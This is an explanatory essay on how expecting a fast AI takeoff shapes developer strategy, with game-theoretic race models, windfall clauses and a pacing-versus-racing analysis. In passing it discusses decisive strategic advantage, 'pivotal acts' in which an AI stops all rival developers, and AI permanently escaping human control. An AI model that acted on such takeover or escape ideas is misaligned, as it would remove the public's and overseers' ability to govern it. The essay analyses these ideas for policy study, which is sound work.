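# The hazards of planning AI strategy around a fast takeoff

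## What is a fast takeoff, and which strategies rest on expecting one?

In discussions of AI, a takeoff is the period in which it goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far above it. A fast takeoff, called a "hard takeoff" in older texts, lasts months or less, which leaves legislatures, regulators and treaty partners too little time to respond while it happens. A slow takeoff lasts years or longer. Some people who expect a fast takeoff have concluded that AI developers should work in secret, merge into one project, or hurry to get there first. Other conclusions are that people worried about safety should seek private influence in companies instead of arguing in public, and that the first developer to succeed should use its AI to stop all the others. Critics of these plans object to what people do in expectation of a fast takeoff, and they can do so without thinking one is unlikely.

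An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It is the usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff, though authors disagree on how sharp the acceleration must be. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, applies the term to years of progress compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The looser definition is the one that matters for strategy, because no policy depends on whether capabilities become infinite.

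A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let one party dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Because the advantage depends on the gap between the leader and the rest, knowing how fast AI improves is not enough to tell who ends up in charge.

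### From Good to Christiano

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with a different claim, that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine. The design argument does not support that urgency, because it concerns only what happens once the machine exists.

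In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff in a series of blog posts, listed as the "AI-Foom Debate" in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky thought that one system might improve itself from near-human to far superhuman ability in a short time. Hanson expected gradual growth across many projects, and doubted that advanced AI would be a single product invented at one time and place. Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast his side as a question about the returns an AI gets from reinvesting its abilities in improving itself. It has a separate section on whether an explosion would be local, inside one project, or distributed over many. Speed and concentration were thus separate questions early on, although later strategies often treat them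 as one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard terms for takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and everything depends on preparations already in place. Much of the present discussion concerns takeoffs lasting months, which Bostrom would have called moderate. A government that knows what is going on can do something in six months but little in an afternoon, so a plan that makes sense for a takeoff of hours may make no sense for one of months.

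Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of advanced AI first, and that version would already transform the economy and military power. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards, and Christiano thought the whole process might take only a few years. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

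Christiano saw that the disagreement mattered for planning. He imagined people carrying out their strategies in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed, while he understood his opponents to be imagining a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### From speed to strategy

The strategies rest on the argument that a fast takeoff would give little warning, allow no second try, and reward whoever gets there first. Their advice is based on these three claims.

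A fast takeoff leaves little time between its start and its end, but it could follow years in which everyone watched AI take over more of its own development. Anyone who expects it to come as a surprise must also assume that the earlier stages will be unimpressive or hidden. They could plausibly be hidden. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, out of the public's sight. But in that case the surprise would result from a decision about disclosure, and developers could decide otherwise.

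Speed also takes away the time to notice and repair a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that sudden jumps in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. For the first attempt to be the only one, however, the mistake must be irreversible, such as a system permanently escaping human control. Whether to expect such a mistake depends on how hard AI is to control, and people who agree about takeoff speed disagree about that.

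Takeoff speed matters most for the advantage gained by arriving first. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If AI starts to advance at twelve times its former pace, that lead becomes worth three years of progress at the old pace. This is the reason for GovAI's warning that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. But the rival may steal the leader's methods, or begin its own takeoff before the leader can use the gap. The acceleration may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Even a "soft" takeoff can produce a decisive lead, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay on the EA Forum entry's reading list.

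The step from these claims to a course of action needs further premises still, and they differ from strategy to strategy.

| Strategy | What speed contributes | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about research | A leak could bring a rival level at the critical moment | The secret holds; rivals would use the results worse; outside scrutiny would have added less safety than secrecy protects |
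| Centralization in one project, or very few | Competing projects have no time to coordinate once the takeoff begins | The merged project stays accountable; other states do not answer with projects of their own |
| Insider strategies | Public debate and legislation take too long | A few people really do decide; the insiders keep their influence and use it well |
| Racing | A small lead widens into a large one | The lead is decisive; the racer is more careful than the rival, and hurry does not use up that care |
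| A pivotal act, which permanently stops others from building dangerous AI | The leader may be without equals only briefly | The lead is decisive; the AI does what its developer intends; the developer's judgment deserves trust |

Most of the dispute is about the right-hand column. Several of its entries depend mainly on whether the people in charge are trustworthy, and no forecast of AI progress is evidence for or against that.

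The same expectation can also support the opposite advice. If nobody will have time to act during a takeoff, governments have reason to arrange reporting, inspection and ways of slowing development openly and in advance, which is broadly what the GovAI paper recommends. Bostrom argues that the outcome would depend on preparations already in place, and those could include a law as well as a secret laboratory. Defenders of secrecy or racing may be able to show that open preparations would fail or come too late, but they need an argument beyond the speed of the takeoff.

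### How far AI research has automated itself

By autumn 2026, the two leading American developers were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. *The window for action may close* (Stan 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from the GovAI paper. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

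These accounts come from the companies themselves. After an expert workshop, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these. The share of work AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about a third faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The true speedup could be higher, since AI helps with the other tasks too, or lower, if people use the time they save to check AI's output.

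Good's "unquestionably" overlooks the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out what the feedback would need to be. Call algorithmic efficiency *A*: the less computing power it takes to train a system to a given level, the higher *A* is. Better algorithms yield more capable AI, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The process accelerates by itself, with no added researchers or chips, if a 1 percent rise in *A* raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent. Below that threshold growth slows down. To apply the test they rearrange it into a product of three elasticities, each being the percentage change in one thing that a 1 percent change in another causes:

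return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to *A* > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and put the response of capability to *A* at about 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

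Cunningham and colleagues had only rough evidence of the actual value. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had by then gained about 16 points since the time when they provided almost no benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the return even further below it. But they also think the return has been rising, so the newest points may add much more than the early ones, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The test also holds the number of chips and researchers constant. Developers are adding both, so progress can be very fast without meeting the threshold.

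Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Assuming AI reaches that point by 2100, he gave about a 10 percent chance that the transition takes less than three months, 25 percent that it takes less than a year, and 50 percent that it takes less than three years. Researchers at Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), later described an explosion driven by software alone, which needs no new chips because AI keeps finding ways to get more from existing ones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would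 compress more than three years of progress into one.

Forecasts that name a date seem more cautious about speed. In a pilot study from August 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median "superforecaster" (a person with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028, but that is a forecast of automation, and the dispute is about how fast things go afterwards. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that even the GovAI paper calls an explosion far from certain. Scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent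 one.

### Three ways a plan can do harm

Because the odds are so unsettled, a plan's results matter under both a fast and a slow takeoff. Let *p* be the chance of a fast takeoff, *G* the gain from a plan if the takeoff is fast, and *L* the loss if it is slow. The plan is worth adopting only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. With Davidson's estimate of 25 percent for a takeoff of under a year, the gain must be more than three times the loss. With his estimate of 10 percent for under three months, it must be more than nine times the loss.

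One criticism is that the plan is harmful if the belief is false. Developers who race for a prize that does not exist, or hide their work from reviewers who would have had years to examine it, incur the loss *L* and gain nothing. A defender can answer that *p* is higher than the critic thinks, or that the stakes in the fast case are so high that even a small *p* justifies the plan.

That answer doesn't rebut the criticism that the plan is harmful even if the belief is true. If there is only one try, a race that cuts into safety work makes it more likely to fail, and secrecy deprives governments of what little warning they might have had. On this view *G* is negative, and the plan does more harm if the takeoff is fast than if it isn't.

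The remaining criticism is that the plan makes the belief more likely to come true. Then *p* is no longer a fact about the world that the planner looks up. Say it is *p*₀ without the plan and *p*₁ with it, and let *D* be how much worse a fast takeoff is than a slow one when nobody adopts the plan. The condition becomes

*p*₁*G* > (1 − *p*₁)*L* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D*

A planner who leaves out the last term will mistakenly rate a plan higher the more it hastens the takeoff, because the takeoff it prepares for becomes more likely.

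Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the case against "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain. People concerned with safety had opposed it because its opaque workings would make it hard to control in a fast takeoff. But an opaque system may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Since a slow takeoff looked so much better to them, they suggested that neuromorphic AI might be preferable. They thought the field had been sensible to work on surviving a fast takeoff, but were less sure that it had given enough weight to how much better a slow one would be.

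## Does a winner-take-all prize make AI developers cut safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple mathematical version of the claim that racing makes a first attempt at advanced AI more likely to fail. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Later researchers have added luck, longer races and profit-sharing to this model or ones like it, and in 2026 two of them tested a related game on real people.

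### A race in which safety costs speed

The model has *n* teams. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on precautions when μ is small.

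A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

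Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this at the time, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then its AI is more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

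*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is more than 1

More rivals make each team less careful, because a team's own shortcuts can hurt it only if it wins. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent, while with five teams *s* falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and only the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff from winning. Staying behind pays (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can safely choose

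*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is more than 1

The leading team can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but takes almost none if it is barely ahead. The best of *n* teams leads the second best by μ/(*n* + 1) on average, so when μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is about 83 percent for five teams and 67 percent for two.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

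| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The percentages depend heavily on μ, so they are not forecasts. μ = 1 means a team that takes no precautions can make up the whole difference between the least and most capable teams. If μ were 5, five uninformed teams would take every precaution even at full enmity.

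### How belief in a fast takeoff changes enmity

Someone who expects AI to advance slowly can tolerate losing, because the loser keeps its customers or its army and may catch up later, so *e* is well below 1. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may think the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and if they also distrust the winner, *e* is close to 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rivalry between countries with a similar variable, "winner's advantage", which ranges from zero to winner-takes-all and depends partly on how quickly winning turns into military power.

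The teams act on what they believe, so a false belief in a fast takeoff is as dangerous here as a true one. If the belief raises *e* from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 60 to 80 percent with five uninformed teams and from 0 to 50 percent with two.

A winner-take-all prize leads teams to cut safety only if they distrust each other. A team that expects its rival to use total victory well has little reason to cut corners to beat it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They noted that this conflicts with their result about information, because teams that keep their capabilities secret find it harder to trust each other.

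Belief in a fast takeoff can also lower enmity, *e*, which is the loss from a rival's win as a fraction of the loss from a disaster, because a fast takeoff may make the disaster worse. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50, and a disaster from which the world recovers at 0, then *e* = 50/100 = 0.5. If the team then decides that a fast takeoff would leave no chance of recovery and values disaster at −100, *e* falls to 50/200 = 0.25. With five uninformed teams, this reduces the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. So a fast-takeoff forecast can make people more careful if they mainly fear that nobody will control the AI, even though it can push people who mainly fear a rival's win to race.

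### Luck, distance and the number of rivals

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. Luck makes cutting corners less tempting, because doing so may not change who wins. Without luck, the paper's formula for uninformed states reduces to the one above, and two fully hostile states with μ = 1 run a 50 percent risk. If a lead of half the capability range gives an 88 percent chance of winning, the risk falls to about 25 percent. If that lead gives only a 73 percent chance, both states take every precaution.

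Luck also weakens the case for keeping states ignorant of how advanced their rivals are. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead in capability is likely to decide the race. People who plan for a fast takeoff often picture such a race. If they are wrong, openness about capabilities may reduce the danger.

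The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which developers imitate whoever is earning more instead of calculating the best choice. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Each step of the race brings in some income, and the first to finish also gets a large prize.

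In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income developers earn along the way. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If all of them are unsafe, they collect the prize 1.5 times as quickly but lose it whenever a setback occurs, so they would all do better being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent. But safe behavior spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, making the unsafe developer's average share three times as large. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up unsafe even though all would gain from being safe.

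In a long race, the steady income counts for more and safe developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues even found cases in which developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group, though that doesn't count the effects on anyone else. If a setback also hurt people with no share in the prize, precautions would be justified at a risk below 33 percent. Developers who wrongly expect a fast takeoff will act as if they were in a short race and give up precautions that would have benefited them in the long race they are actually in.

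Adding competitors usually increases the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but below the critical number of firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into precautions. In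 the original model, however, more teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

None of this shows how much of the danger the prize itself causes, because a developer might also hurry if it bears only part of the harm it risks for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the two causes. In its baseline scenario, three labs race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If arriving early no longer helps a lab win the prize, they take 55 months and the risk falls to 12 percent. If they all follow a single pace chosen to maximize their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Measured this way, the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent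 of the risk above that 6 percent. But if each lab first has to count all the harm that its own research risks, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, and no single figure is right.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario and chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The model therefore isn't evidence that real labs hurry because of the prize. It is more informative about attempts to make the race safer. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the labs respond by moving more of the rest from serving customers to research, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Gan contrasts these labs, which pick one pace and keep to it, with the two firms in a 2026 model by Fudenberg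 and Koh, which adjust their pace as they go and stop racing if the risk is high enough.

### Making the prize smaller

If developers fear a rival's victory because the winner takes everything, they could agree beforehand to share the winnings. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such an agreement, called a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. They meant it mainly to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the Armstrong model and found that it also makes the race safer.

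The clause works by lowering enmity. Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge, and let *d* measure how much they dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes, where 0 means that they like it as much as keeping the money and 1 means that they find it as bad as a disaster. Firms then behave as if enmity were

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

If firms don't mind the donations at all, pledging half the prize halves enmity. For five uninformed, fully hostile firms, this lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. If they mind the donations somewhat (*d* = 0.4), the same pledge lowers it only to 68 percent. Pledging the whole prize removes all reason to cut safety.

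Firms might even want to sign the clause. In an example with two firms, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, Bova and colleagues found that both gain from pledging the whole prize if *d* is at most about 0.4, because they value the added safety more than the profits they give up. Signing is more attractive in more dangerous races. To discourage firms from staying out while the others sign, the clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined.

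The clause's main weakness is enforcement, which a fast takeoff would make harder. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a large enough windfall may gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A firm with a decisive strategic advantage would certainly have that power, and rivals who foresee this would have little reason to race less. The clause also assumes that the winner can share the prize like money, but a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears military domination. So the clause would probably do the most good where AI is very profitable but the winner still has to obey a court.

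### An experiment with a race

Few researchers have tested whether people behave like the teams in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them up as rival companies developing a technology. They analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose all their earnings from the game in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

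The researchers' main predictions, registered before they collected the data, failed. They expected a ceiling of 90 percent to make people more careful than one of 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A player's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, also didn't predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The researchers added the group with the 10 percent ceiling later.

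They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

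Since these patterns came from a search after the planned tests had failed, researchers would need to find them again in new data before relying on them. They also don't show that one move causes the next, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. More importantly, every participant had a rival and the prize never changed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without competition or with a smaller prize. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger others.

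Copying a rival's recklessness is consistent with what Han and colleagues assumed about some of the developers in their model. Whether a developer that has fallen behind takes more risks probably depends on what it expects to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states. In that model, a state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. Hostility would then matter for followers as well as leaders.

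### Do the assumptions hold?

In the original model, every gain in safety brings an equal loss of speed. Some safety work, such as months of testing before a release, clearly does slow a developer down, but other work makes the product better. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, argued that teams need their AI to be safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and in research progress support each other. But customers reward only the safety they can notice, so a company has much stronger commercial reasons to stop its AI from giving wrong answers or deleting files than to guard against a rare disaster that no customer has ever seen. The original model fits precautions against such disasters better. Armstrong and colleagues also saw a practical use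 for the distinction, and suggested steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

The model also has a disaster strike everyone alike. One might expect this to make teams careful, but it does the opposite. Let *v* be what the other teams get when the winner's AI fails. Repeating the calculation for uninformed teams gives

*s* = (μ/*n* + *v*)/(*e* + *v*), or 1 if that is more than 1

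At *v* = 0 this is the original formula. With five fully hostile teams and μ = 1, raising *v* to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to about 53 percent. If a reckless winner ruins only itself, much as when an accident bankrupts one company, the others can let it go first without being ruined. If it would ruin them too, as with a permanent loss of control over AI, holding back doesn't protect them. Dziuda uses this to explain why firms race against their own interest. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each state's caution then does less to protect it.

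Finally, the teams in the model know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, while real developers may not believe in the danger at all. If two fully hostile, uninformed teams underestimate the added danger by a fifth, then with μ = 1, by the same reasoning, they choose *s* = 0.25 instead of 0.5. The true risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent, so a little optimism can do as much harm as a large increase in enmity.

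A developer that takes the risk seriously doesn't have to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an interactive essay on LessWrong, disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, and lets readers enter their own probability of doom. In the Armstrong model, a team that stays out gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and *s* is the rival's safety level. At full enmity (*e* = 1) that is zero, so the team loses nothing by racing. But if *e* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.8, staying out is worth 0.6, more than the 0.5 the team could get by winning with a safety level of 0.5.

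Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe while investing billions in development. UChicago Harris presents a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as an explanation. In the model, each firm would prefer a slower race but cannot slow down alone, so some may sincerely ask for regulation. However, a leader who privately thinks the danger is small, or who believes that only competitors are careless, would also keep building. To slow down, a leader who doubts the danger would need evidence of it, one who distrusts competitors would need a reason to trust them, and one who already fears a catastrophe would need rules that bind everyone.

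## Can rival developers hold each other back, and does hidden progress prevent it?

Rival developers might slow down without outside rules if each can watch the other and respond. The one-shot race model excludes this possibility because its teams choose their precautions only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and ask when seeking profit alone would keep both at a safe pace.

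### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing removes the danger only once the threshold has caught up.

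A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose that both firms start exactly at the threshold and that λ is constant above it. If they pace, they both move at speed *g*, so their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and no disaster happens. If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time, which lowers their present value just as adding λ to the discount rate would. Per unit of current profit, the two plans are worth

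pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is at least as good as racing once the hazard reaches 0.05 per unit of time. If the hazard is 0.10 and *r* is 0.15, pacing is worth 10 and racing 6.7.

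This compares two futures that the firms enter together. Each firm controls only its own speed, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would start pacing or continue it.

The comparison also counts only the firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms prefer to race, even though racing makes a disaster certain eventually, with a 63 percent chance of one within 25 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would race in fewer cases if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

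### When pacing can last

A firm benefits less from slowing down alone. It gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its own profits while its rival's progress keeps hurting it as before. It avoids the hazard only while it is ahead, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable. Against a rival that always races, slowing down temporarily is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 in the example.

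These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy.

- Below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has level firms pacing forever.
- From 0.05 to 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
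- Above 0.15, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each is right to race if it expects the other to race. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a similar position in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so."

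A leading firm can lose little by testing whether its rival will slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, which uses different values, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing and ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have had if it had never slowed down. If the rival starts pacing once it catches up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in.

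However, the firms can't wait too long to start pacing. Once they are above the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard remains during the pause. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, level firms would rather keep racing than pause for more than about 3.2 units of time. After racing for about 3.2 units of time, they would need a pause that long, and from then on neither wants to stop, even if the other would stop too.

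### Hidden progress

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm's rival sees its capabilities only when it deploys them, after a lag *L*. A firm can then pretend to pace while it races in secret. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can't close this gap because both firms have the same top speed.

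Cheating becomes more attractive as the lag grows. With a hazard of 0.10 and the other values as before, their formula makes cheating worth 20 − 13.3 exp(−0.05*L*). That is 6.7 with no lag, the same as open racing, and it passes the value of pacing, 10, when the lag reaches about 5.8. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Equilibria if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
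|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Racing only | None |
| 0.06 | Racing and pacing | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | Racing and pacing | 5.8 |
| 0.14 | Racing and pacing | 18.5 |
| 0.16 | Pacing only | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing. If the hazard is above 0.15, a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out. But when there is a lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, because if two firms are tied and one never slows down, the other cannot reduce the shared danger by slowing down alone.

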